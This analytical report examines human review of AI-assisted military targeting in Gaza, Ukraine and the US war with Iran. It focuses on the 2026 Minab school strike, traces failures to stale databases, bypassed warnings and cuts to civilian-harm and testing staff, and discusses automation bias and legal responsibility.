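Counts of civilian casualties are also in dispute. In early 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian deaths from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, although *The Intercept* had obtained internal documents in which the command tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone. DeCamp (2026) notes in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that in 2025 the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments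 of civilian harm.

### Gaza: twenty seconds, or a full examination

The most detailed allegations of hasty review concern three Israeli systems. Gospel proposes buildings as targets. Lavender gives each of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. "Where's Daddy" tracks people already on a target list and reports when they enter their homes.

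The claim about 20 seconds comes from Israeli intelligence personnel who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues' account of that reporting, staff used to verify by hand both a person's status as a senior operative and where he lived before nominating him as a target. In the first two weeks of the war that began in October 2023, they checked samples of Lavender's list in this way. When a sample was 90 percent accurate, they stopped, and officers treated the list much like an order. The remaining check took about 20 seconds and served mainly to confirm that the person was male.

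If that is accurate, the question reviewers asked matters more than the time they spent on it. Checking only a person's sex can catch a woman whom the software listed by mistake, but not a civilian man whose recorded habits resemble a fighter's, even if the reviewer takes ten minutes. The sample check was a sounder method because staff compared the software's output with evidence from elsewhere. But a result of 90 percent means that one name in ten was wrong, and someone decided that this was good enough to end the checks.

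The Israeli military rejects this account. In June 2024 it repeated that such systems are "merely tools" for analysts and that analysts identify every target themselves. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an international association of Jewish lawyers, the military confines AI to the early phase of gathering intelligence, and experts, including legal advisers, check the facts later. Commanders are supposed to start from the underlying sensor data, the dates of images and intercepted communications, and then apply their own judgment. A rule requiring someone to check dates could have saved thirty people at the grain store.

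The two accounts are less contradictory than they seem, since one describes procedure and the other describes what some staff did under pressure. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an analyst who suggests that the military meant Lavender to be a store of intelligence but may have used it to validate targets. The 20 seconds could also have been one of several steps. The anonymous sources may not represent every unit, and a written procedure is weak evidence of what happened in the busiest weeks. Logs of how long each file stayed open and which other sources analysts consulted would settle much of the disagreement.

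The +972 report that carried the 20-second claim also describes a separate decision about how confident the software had to be before commanders accepted a name. Whoever makes that decision is in effect reviewing thousands of people at once. One of the report's sources said that Lavender's list reached 37,000 people at its peak, and that the number kept changing as staff moved the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

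Average accuracy can mislead reviewers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a list contains 10,000 names, 90 percent of them correct. Commanders want more targets, so they accept lower scores and add 5,000 names, half of them correct. The accuracy of the whole list falls only to about 77 percent. A reviewer who remembers that the system "is 90 percent accurate" will trust the new names far too much, and a 20-second check of each person's sex will catch few of the mistakes.

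The pace in Gaza was high but need not have forced such short checks. By the military's figures, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 429 a day. At that rate, 45 reviewers could have spent an hour on each target. An Israeli colonel told the *Jerusalem Post* that the military could for the first time assemble new targets faster than it attacked them. A force with more nominations than it can strike can reject the doubtful ones without slowing down. But one of +972's sources said superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced, which would have given them an incentive to keep doubtful ones.

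### Ukraine's fast links between observers and guns

Published descriptions of Ukrainian systems explain how information moves in more detail than how anyone checks it. Kropyva, a program that volunteers developed in 2014, is reportedly used by 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners. Reconnaissance staff enter a target's coordinates on a tablet, and the program sends them to the nearest artillery battery and helps with the firing calculations. A person has therefore looked at the target and chosen to report it before any gun crew receives the coordinates. Some experts class such programs as traditional software, with little or no AI.

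Griselda, which uses AI, gathers intelligence from satellites, drones, social media and hacked enemy databases. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, wrote that information takes 28 seconds to get from the system to its recipient. That figure measures only delivery. A commander might then act on the message at once or spend an hour checking it, so the figure is not comparable to the 20 seconds in Gaza.

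American staff have done part of the targeting work for Ukraine from a distance. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven sent Ukraine large numbers of what US officials called "points of interest". The term left Ukrainians to decide whether a point was a target, although Manson writes that it sometimes felt as if the Americans were all but entering the coordinates into the weapons. Under this arrangement, each army could review the target independently, but neither might do so if the Americans assume that the Ukrainians will check it on the spot and the Ukrainians assume that a location from US intelligence needs no checking.

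Most of the reporting on these systems describes their use against Russian troops and equipment, often near a front line. Errors can still kill civilians or friendly soldiers, but reviewers need less background information to decide whether an armoured vehicle in a field is military than to decide whether a man in an apartment block is a combatant. If fast review works for Ukrainian artillery, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would work in a city.

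### What secrecy hides

Outsiders usually cannot tell which strikes involved AI, and the US military has said that it cannot always tell either. In February 2024 a US air strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI to find targets, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When Airwars (2026) and *The Independent* asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is literally true, the military could not compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI, even internally.

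Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that people double-checked Maven's recommendations for the more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. The public does not know what the second check involved or how often it changed anything.

The most useful missing number is how often reviewers reject a nomination, which neither the US nor the Israeli military publishes. If reviewers in Iran or Gaza had rejected a third of what the software proposed, it would be hard to call them a rubber stamp. A very low rate would be more ambiguous, because reviewers who rejected 10 of 1,000 nominations might have caught every wrong one or only 10 of 200 wrong ones.

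To tell these cases apart, someone would have to reinvestigate a sample of the approved nominations with new evidence. The figures would also have to distinguish targets that staff rejected as civilian from those they abandoned because the aircraft had run out of bombs.

Some of the secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew that an algorithm performed badly in snow would move launchers when it snowed, and a list of rejected targets would reveal what the force had been watching. These concerns apply much less to a single percentage covering a whole campaign, published a year after it ended.

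## What investigated failures show about where review broke down

Unlike campaign totals, an inquiry into a mistaken attack can establish what each person knew and when. In two older air defence cases, crews made opposite mistakes with their software.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One officer suggested that it might be an airliner. The captain, who had less than four minutes to decide, gave the order to fire, and all 290 people on board the aircraft died. The Navy's inquiry concluded that stress and fixation on the task may have led the crew to distort the data without realising it. Later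 investigations also blamed overwhelmed personnel, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The case fits algorithm aversion only loosely, because Aegis displayed an altitude, which the crew misread, but gave no advice that the aircraft was an airliner.

During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews trusted incorrect classifications. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had little other information because the Tornado's identification transponder was not working and the battery was still waiting for its own communications equipment. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after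 the software misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

A rule to trust the system would have saved the airliner but not the Tornado. A little more time might have saved both, because better evidence was about to arrive without anyone having to request it. The airliner's altitude was still rising, and the British board thought the Patriot software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

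### Minab: what is official and what is not

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, was a different kind of failure. People briefed on a preliminary US military inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that American forces had hit the school with a Tomahawk cruise missile by mistake. They were attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards next door, and the school building had once belonged to that base.

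Very little of this is official. The Pentagon says it is investigating, and Admiral Cooper has said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Nearly everything else comes from satellite images or unnamed officials. Anyone can recheck the commercial images. The officials may know more, but many work for agencies that could be blamed.

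The Pentagon had still not released the inquiry's findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. An officer from outside US Central Command had submitted a report in April, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. An official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported lawmakers' demand for publication on 13 July.

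Counts of the dead differ, partly because they come from different times and methods.

| Count reported by | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| O'Connor | 156, including 120 children | Not stated |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 victims identified by name: 123 children and 34 adults |
| The Washington Post | At least 175 | Iranian state media, March |
| Cohen | 182: 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media |

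The best-documented death toll is in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, because the group spent months matching names and ages to open sources. It named 123 children, all 13 or younger. The adults included 26 staff members and five parents who each lost at least one child. Airwars also estimates that the strike injured between 95 and 111 people. Its upper limit for all deaths, 168, is the same as the state media's count of children, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

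### The building changed and the record did not

Satellite images provide the firmest evidence about the first stage, record-keeping. The Times found that a fence had separated the building from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports a wall in 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016. The watchtowers near the building also disappeared. By 2018, a single image showed walls painted blue and pink, with a football pitch and playground markings on the asphalt.

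US databases still listed the site as military, but accounts of the exact label differ. People briefed on the inquiry told the Times that "target coding" from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) marked the school as a military target, and that Central Command officers used this outdated data to create the coordinates. One of the Post's sources said the building was listed as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether staff had confused the two. If the label was "factory", that alone should have led someone to ask who would be inside on a Saturday morning, a working day in Iran.

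One analyst caught the error in 2019 and recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. The tool was not linked to the authoritative target database, the official record from which US targets are developed, and the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. This account comes from people familiar with the inquiry, not from a published document, but other reports based on unnamed officials agree on the main point.

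The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the pitch and painted walls were already there, so its age would be only part of the explanation. Either nobody studied it closely, or those who did already believed they were looking at a military building, much as the imaginary analyst mistook grain trucks for ammunition trucks.

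It is also unclear who should have corrected the entry. Each target in the DIA's database has an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that in this case it was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. A former senior defence official, quoted in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that specialists designate such buildings years in advance, under several layers of oversight. The entry may then go unchecked until the military considers a strike. Catching an error in an old entry therefore depends heavily on the review just before an attack, when staff have the least time.

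### The last days before the strike

That review had at least three parts, and unnamed officials have described problems with each.

The first was the response to warnings that intelligence was old. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts to re-verify such intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN senior commanders bypassed the alerts in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. The reports do not establish whether there was an alert on the school's own entry or whether commanders received a general warning that much of the list was old. The difference matters a great deal for judging the commanders, because a warning on one entry would have required a single check, while a warning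 about thousands of entries would have left them knowing only that some unknown number were wrong.

Vetting by the intelligence agencies was optional. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether it asked the agencies to vet this one. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Three people who know the process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed of the operation.

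No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site, according to Bloomberg's investigation of the unreleased inquiry. These specialists work with commanders on target plans and check that targets are military (Michigan Public, 2026). The Pentagon had cut their number by about 90 percent. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation in a partisan newsletter. Its headline mentions only AI, but the text lists reliance on AI as one of three causes.

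Bloomberg's sources also said staff had little time. An order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and with Maven's help staff did in minutes what had once taken hours. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets. These accounts can both be true, because the two forces had hit almost 9,000 targets by 11 March, so thousands of hours may average about an hour or less per target. Staff also added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, although the Post could not establish whether the school was among them.

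Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and that it did not. CNN reported that warnings existed. These accounts could both be true if the alerts were in a different program, or if they reached senior commanders while the staff preparing the targets saw nothing unusual. Each group of sources may also be protecting someone, since the staff have a poor excuse if alerts were on the screen, and the commanders had nothing to bypass if there were none. The logs of both programs would resolve the discrepancy.

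### Approval, launch and assessment

A person approved the target, but nobody has said publicly who it was. The Post reports that US strikes are usually approved by a three-star commander after legal advisers have reviewed the case. It is also not known what the approver saw. If the brief was like those Ekelhof describes, which are condensed from much longer folders, it may have left out the date of the underlying intelligence.

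A Tomahawk flies to its coordinates without a crew, so no pilot could see the painted walls and break off the attack. Newer versions can be redirected in flight, but only if someone has a reason to redirect them. Choosing this weapon removed one of the later checks in the targeting cycle, though sending pilots to an Iranian naval base would have put them in danger. The loss of that check is a good reason to make the earlier checks stricter.

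The timing of the attack made the error much worse. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* reports that about 260 pupils were in the building. The provincial governor put the attack at 10.45 a.m., but a father told the Post that he was waiting at the door when the first missile struck at about 11.20. Amnesty International UK's *USA/Iran* includes a resident's account that staff had begun calling parents at around 10 a.m. The building would probably have been empty at night, but a planner would choose to strike then for that reason only after learning that children used it by day.

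The review after the strike also stopped early. Cohen reports that within a week analysts had completed the first two stages of damage assessment, which ask basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. The third stage, in which the DIA normally reviews all the imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official replied that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage and that the two could not run together. Agencies that may have caused an error should arguably be kept out of the investigation. However, Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders kept striking targets in Iran using the same databases. The inquiry could have sent out a one-page warning about old entries while still protecting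 its evidence.

### Human error, software or haste

Officials told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. The site was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and people failed to correct the entry. An internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. Software might have done better by reading more sources than analysts can.

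A strike from before the age of AI supports this argument by showing that a stale or false record can pass several human reviews. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to the Times. When Thomas Pickering, a senior US diplomat, explained the error to China's government, he described the database reviews as circular, because reviewers had compared the target's data with information that came from the same mistake. One intelligence officer had doubted the identification and telephoned colleagues, but the bombing went ahead.

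Nobody has produced evidence that an algorithm mistook the school for a naval building, although headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) suggest a broader case against the software. Maven suggested targets for the campaign, but the Post's sources did not establish that it suggested this one. If it did, it probably passed on a label that people had written. The more serious charge is that staff stopped looking for outdated records because they relied on Maven to find them. If they did, and Maven was not built or set up for that task, they made an error of omission, the kind that training in automation bias did not reduce in the earlier experiments.

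Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its claim about the data is persuasive, because government agencies own the target records and have a duty to update them. Whether anyone should have expected Maven to find deficiencies depends on the contract, the training and what the company told its users, none of which is public. Palantir has since added a function that does this, so such a check was possible, but that doesn't show the company had promised one. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. If he is right, the Pentagon is at least as responsible as Palantir for the missing check.

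Haste may explain why the final review missed the error, but it is a weaker explanation for the seven years before that, because the database stayed wrong through long periods of peace when nobody was rushing. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone did so here. The procedure has a weakness at any pace, because reviewers must already be suspicious before they request the most useful tool. Albergotti calls the changes at the school subtle and argues that nobody would notice them without comparing images from different dates.

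That seems fair for the new wall, but less so for a football pitch and brightly painted walls. A base can have a pitch too, and everyone who looks at the pictures today knows the answer. Still, the analyst in 2019 saw the change without knowing the answer.

The workload was also feasible. On the assumptions used earlier, 18 reviewers spending ten minutes on each target could re-check 1,000 fixed targets in a day. The United States and Israel chose when the war began. They may have had a sound military reason to hit the naval base in the first hours, before its boats could put to sea, but it is much harder to see why one old building at the edge of the site could not wait.

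The evidence most plausibly suggests that people and databases caused the error, and that haste and misplaced reliance on software removed chances to catch it. Lewis said civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. The published inquiry could change this conclusion, particularly if it shows that software raised the school's priority or hid the date of its entry.

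### War crime, violation or mistake

The strike may have been unlawful even if it was a mistake. Lawfare points out that US forces could have violated the law of war if they failed to take the necessary measures, including keeping their no-strike lists up to date. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. This argument is strong because the target was a fixed building that staff could have checked against recent images. It would be weaker if the inquiry showed that someone had checked carefully but misread a good image.

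*The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) sets out questions for the Pentagon's investigators. The post's introduction raises one about Iran, which placed a school beside a military base. Defenders have a duty to keep civilians away from military objectives where they can, but a defender's breach does not release the attacker from the duty to verify.

UN-backed experts reported in September, but news outlets differ on how firm their finding was. According to heise online's *UN* (2026), the UN regards the strike as a war crime and blames outdated target data for it. Erfan writes that the strike "likely" meets the definition, and a headline linked in Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) refers to "possible" war crimes. Such experts can collect evidence and draw conclusions, but they cannot convict anyone.

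Whether a violation is also a crime depends mainly on the state of mind of the people involved, so Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, treats lawful, unlawful and criminal as separate possibilities. An officer who honestly believed the building was a naval facility did not intend to attack a school. But some courts have accepted less than intent. In the Galić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though lawyers dispute how widely that applies. The reported warnings therefore matter more to criminal responsibility than the old label does, because a commander who knowingly accepted a high risk that a particular building was civilian is in a different legal position from one who knew only that a long list contained old entries.

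In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, by the international law scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), examined whether the available evidence establishes a violation. Without the Pentagon's report, any such analysis has to rely on press accounts for two decisive facts: which checks the staff made and the content of the warnings commanders received.

### Who could have stopped it

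A competent reviewer could have prevented the strike at several points, though not always with the information already in the file.

| Stage | Person | What would have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping, from 2019 | The analyst, or whoever was responsible for the entry | A way to get the note into the target database |
| Vetting | An intelligence analyst | A recent image, or an internet search |
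| Validation | A legal adviser | Asking for the date of the evidence, and holding the target until someone updated it |
| Final review, 24 to 48 hours before | A target reviewer | Comparing old and new images without waiting for an anomaly |
| Approval | The commander | Taking targets with old intelligence off the first day's list |
| Launch | The missile's operators | Very little, unless someone warned them |

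The earliest opportunity to correct the entry, in 2019, was also the easiest, because somebody had already done the difficult part. Correcting it then would have removed the danger from every later plan that used the entry. The best remaining chance was at the vetting stage, where analysts have the skill and access to look beyond the file.

More time at final approval would probably not have saved the school by itself. If the commander had spent an hour on the brief instead of a minute, the label, the coordinates and the legal reasoning would all have stayed the same. The Tornado case was different because the aircraft's changing course would have corrected the software within moments. At Minab, the extra hour would have helped only if the commander had used it to request a new image, which anyone earlier in the process could also have done.

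If CNN's sources are right, the commander, unlike the lawyer and the analysts, had both a warning that the intelligence was old and the authority to act on it. Holding the flagged targets would have taken almost no time, but it would have meant starting the war with a shorter list. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many entries had the same warning, so we don't know how much shorter the list would have been.

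## What audits and staffing records show about capacity to review

Every check that might have saved the school in Minab needed a trained person with time to make it and a record that person could correct. US audits and personnel figures partly show whether such people and records exist.

### The office for responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that effort over two years. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the Chief Digital and AI Office writes guidance and offers tools, and each service or agency applies them to its own systems. The head of that office reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025 and now reports to an under secretary.

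A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the Pentagon's responsible AI work, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three, and its officials told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the others while it restructured, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials had other priorities. During that time, Air Force staff struggled to find out how other parts of the department handled oversight. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

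These people work on assessment, testing and monitoring, and none of them check targets. Their work might help a reviewer learn where a program tends to fail. The seven empty posts make it less likely that reviewers get good information about their tools, but they are not evidence that a particular target went unchecked. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, or 126 for each of the three people, although the services also have their own staff.

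GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025, asking each about one AI system. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use, and three did not know (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four said no requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI. The "don't know" answers are worrying because an office that does not monitor outputs cannot warn reviewers when a system starts making more mistakes.

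Marine Corps respondents said that the responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, where staff do much of the targeting work. The Air Force complained that suppliers disclosed too little about the data or algorithms behind their proprietary models.

GAO warns that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The sample included automatic target recognition, but other systems in it may have been unrelated to targeting. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, but the survey did not measure whether anyone using the systems could catch an error.

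GAO recommended that the office give the council a written charter and address its staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but gave no completion date. In 2023, GAO had recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and the department agreed only in part. It planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish, GAO reports. Until the labeling is finished, nobody can calculate how many AI specialists the department lacks.

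Outsiders now have less information than they did. The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, and its website now lists only two officials. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source said its director had left the post and that several senior roles were vacant.

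### Civilian-harm specialists

The largest known staffing cut affects people who worked much closer to individual strikes. In March 2025, the Daily Herald reported that nearly 170 personnel advised military leaders on limiting civilian casualties. The later cut of about 90 percent would leave roughly 17. The Pentagon reassigned some of the others instead of dismissing them, so some of their knowledge may still be in use.

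According to Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, these specialists worked at every combatant command, a headquarters that runs US operations in a region or field, and advised its commander. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the programme called for live maps of where civilians were and a deeper analysis of the risks before an attack. In the grain-store example, such a map could have shown that thirty people arrived each morning, which would have helped even a reviewer who believed the ammunition label.

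The specialists' main base was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. It shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, seven civilians and two military personnel, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited by Turse (2026) in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Just Security counts seven, probably because it leaves out the two military personnel. At Central Command, which ran the war against Iran, the number of specialists fell from ten to one (Zhang, 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*).

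Before the cuts, the centre had given basic training to 212 people from the commands, intelligence agencies and other bodies. It had also been developing a database of incidents in which US forces harmed civilians, but the Pentagon scrapped it. Reviewers could have used the database to learn which kinds of target they tended to get wrong. Defence officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents, including Minab.

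Funding has also fallen. A 2024 staffing study estimated that the full programme needed $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for fiscal year 2026, about 16 percent of that estimate, and Just Security found no dedicated funding in the Pentagon's 2027 request.

The centre still exists because Congress requires it by law. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that requirement, according to an inspector general's report described in Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. ProPublica reports that the inspector general also found defence leaders had "withheld access" to tools that track the programme's progress. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary in May 2026 that the department was breaking the law.

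### Independent testers

The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials in which ordinary users try major systems under realistic conditions, and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from about 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. He argued that some of its functions were redundant and slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

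That order capped the office's staff, and the office may now employ fewer people than the cap allows. The later proposal to cut its budget by two-thirds suggests that the Pentagon still wants it to be small. The services run most trials and can continue to, but a service that has already chosen a system has more reason than an outside office to judge it leniently.

Useful trials of decision-support systems would test the staff as well as the program, for example by planting errors for the staff to find. With half as many people as before, the office has to choose between such trials and its older work on aircraft, ships and missiles.

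### A target database from the 1980s

Specialists and testers depend on the underlying records. MIDB, the database at the centre of US targeting, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Decoder reports that the DIA is replacing it with a more automated system, MARS, which is years behind schedule. In 2020, GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. Such a gap kept commanders from seeing the 2019 note about the Minab school. The problem extended beyond Iran to Syria, where some target data in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. A DIA spokesperson did not directly address Bloomberg's questions about the flaws and the delay, but pointed to the thorough work of the analysts assigned to targets.

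Thorough review by hand takes many hours. Suppose a database holds 100,000 entries and an analyst needs an hour to check one against new images. An analyst with 1,500 hours a year for this can check 1,500 entries. Twenty analysts would need 40 months to check the whole database, while 67 could check it every year. If the real numbers are at all similar, the Pentagon could afford the larger team, and its priorities are part of the reason the database has old entries.

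MARS could help most by moving information between systems, so that a correction in one system reaches the others. It would not show which of two conflicting records is right. If the 2019 note had appeared beside the old military label, someone would still have had to look at the building and decide.

### A career field in decline

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, thinks few people could make such decisions. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had nearly died out as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs.

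His explanation is plausible, because someone who spends years following individual suspects by drone gets little practice maintaining files on thousands of buildings in another country. But this is one well-placed person's recollection, and he gives no number of trained targeters, then or now. The services may have trained more since 2017. Shanahan does not accept the shortage as a defence, and said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

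Broader personnel figures do not single out targeting staff. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) shows that the Pentagon had over 793,000 civilian employees in January 2025 and about 771,000 that September, a fall of roughly 3 percent. The department also approved some 53,200 deferred resignations, under which staff took paid leave before departing. It could have lost none of its civilian targeters or far more than 3 percent of them.

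Congress can restore a post in the next budget, but an analyst may need years to learn what an Iranian naval base normally looks like. Teaching people to use Maven is faster, and its user numbers have grown very quickly, but using it is a different skill from judging what a building is for.

### The administration's case for fewer people

Hegseth has made "lethality" his priority and said the civilian cuts would streamline the department and free it for critical missions. *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) reports that an Army official described absorbing the civilian-harm centre into other offices as part of wider streamlining. When the AI office abolished its technology directorate, an official told DefenseScoop that this had minimal effect on the office's mission.

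Commanders and their lawyers keep the duty to verify targets even if an advisory office is cut. A headquarters can also accumulate staff who write guidance that nobody uses, and cutting their positions may make it clearer who is responsible.

The Pentagon offered commanders three options for the civilian-harm programme: a 65 percent cut in staff, a small central office, or abolition. The commanders, however, all opposed the cuts and said the programme helped them do their jobs, as Megan Rose of ProPublica reports in WJCT's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). Their unanimous objection carries considerable weight because the streamlining was supposed to help them. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the Pentagon may now restore part of the programme.

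The Pentagon also cannot show that its wider civilian cuts did little damage. Officials told GAO about better organisation in some places and strained capacity in others, and GAO found that the Pentagon had no plan to assess the lessons of the cuts. The Pentagon agreed to make one.

Officials also expect AI to do some of the work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who now oversees the AI office, said in June 2026 that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 (*Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*). That saving is believable for a report because readers in the department know the subject and can correct the draft. Michael's estimate did not cover target review, where the reviewer often has to find a fact that is missing from the file.

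The civilian-harm centre is developing its own AI assistant to speed up assessments. It might translate witness statements or match reports of deaths to strike logs, which would help the centre's nine people. But if it halved the time for each assessment, they could do the work of 18 people, fewer than half of the 40 the centre used to have.

### What a headcount can settle

Staff numbers are most useful for estimating the maximum review a force could have done. US forces struck an average of about 342 targets a day in the first 38 days against Iran. On the assumptions of the earlier staffing formula, Central Command's one remaining specialist would have had 1.7 minutes for each target. The original team of ten would have had 17 minutes for each target, or a full hour for 28 percent of them. Even that team could not have examined every target closely and would have had to select the difficult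 cases for closer review.

The cut mattered more before the war. Over six months of ordinary eight-hour days, ten specialists could have spent an hour on each of about 10,000 targets, while one could have covered about 1,000. Many of the Iranian sites had been in US files for years. A force that keeps few specialists in peacetime loses its best chance to review fixed targets, and can't make up for it by working faster once the strikes begin.

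These are upper limits on review, and the actual amount may have been far lower. Ten specialists who all trusted the same old entry would also have approved the school as a target. A person in a filled post may have no access to the target list, and a lawyer or analyst with a different job title may do the work of a vacant post. The cuts came only in 2025, so they cannot explain why the Minab entry stayed wrong from 2019 to 2024.

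To judge the quality of the specialists' advice, the Pentagon would have to look at what that advice changed. Central Command could compare how often it dropped or altered a target on their advice before and after the cuts. It would need to measure this as a share of the cases they reviewed, since one person will raise fewer objections than ten, however good the advice is.

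## Whether software can check the targets that software helps to produce

By the earlier estimate, twenty analysts would need 40 months to compare 100,000 target records with new images. A program could make a rougher comparison every time a satellite passed over. It would look for signs that a record is wrong and send any record that shows them to a person, who would still have to decide whether the building is a lawful target.

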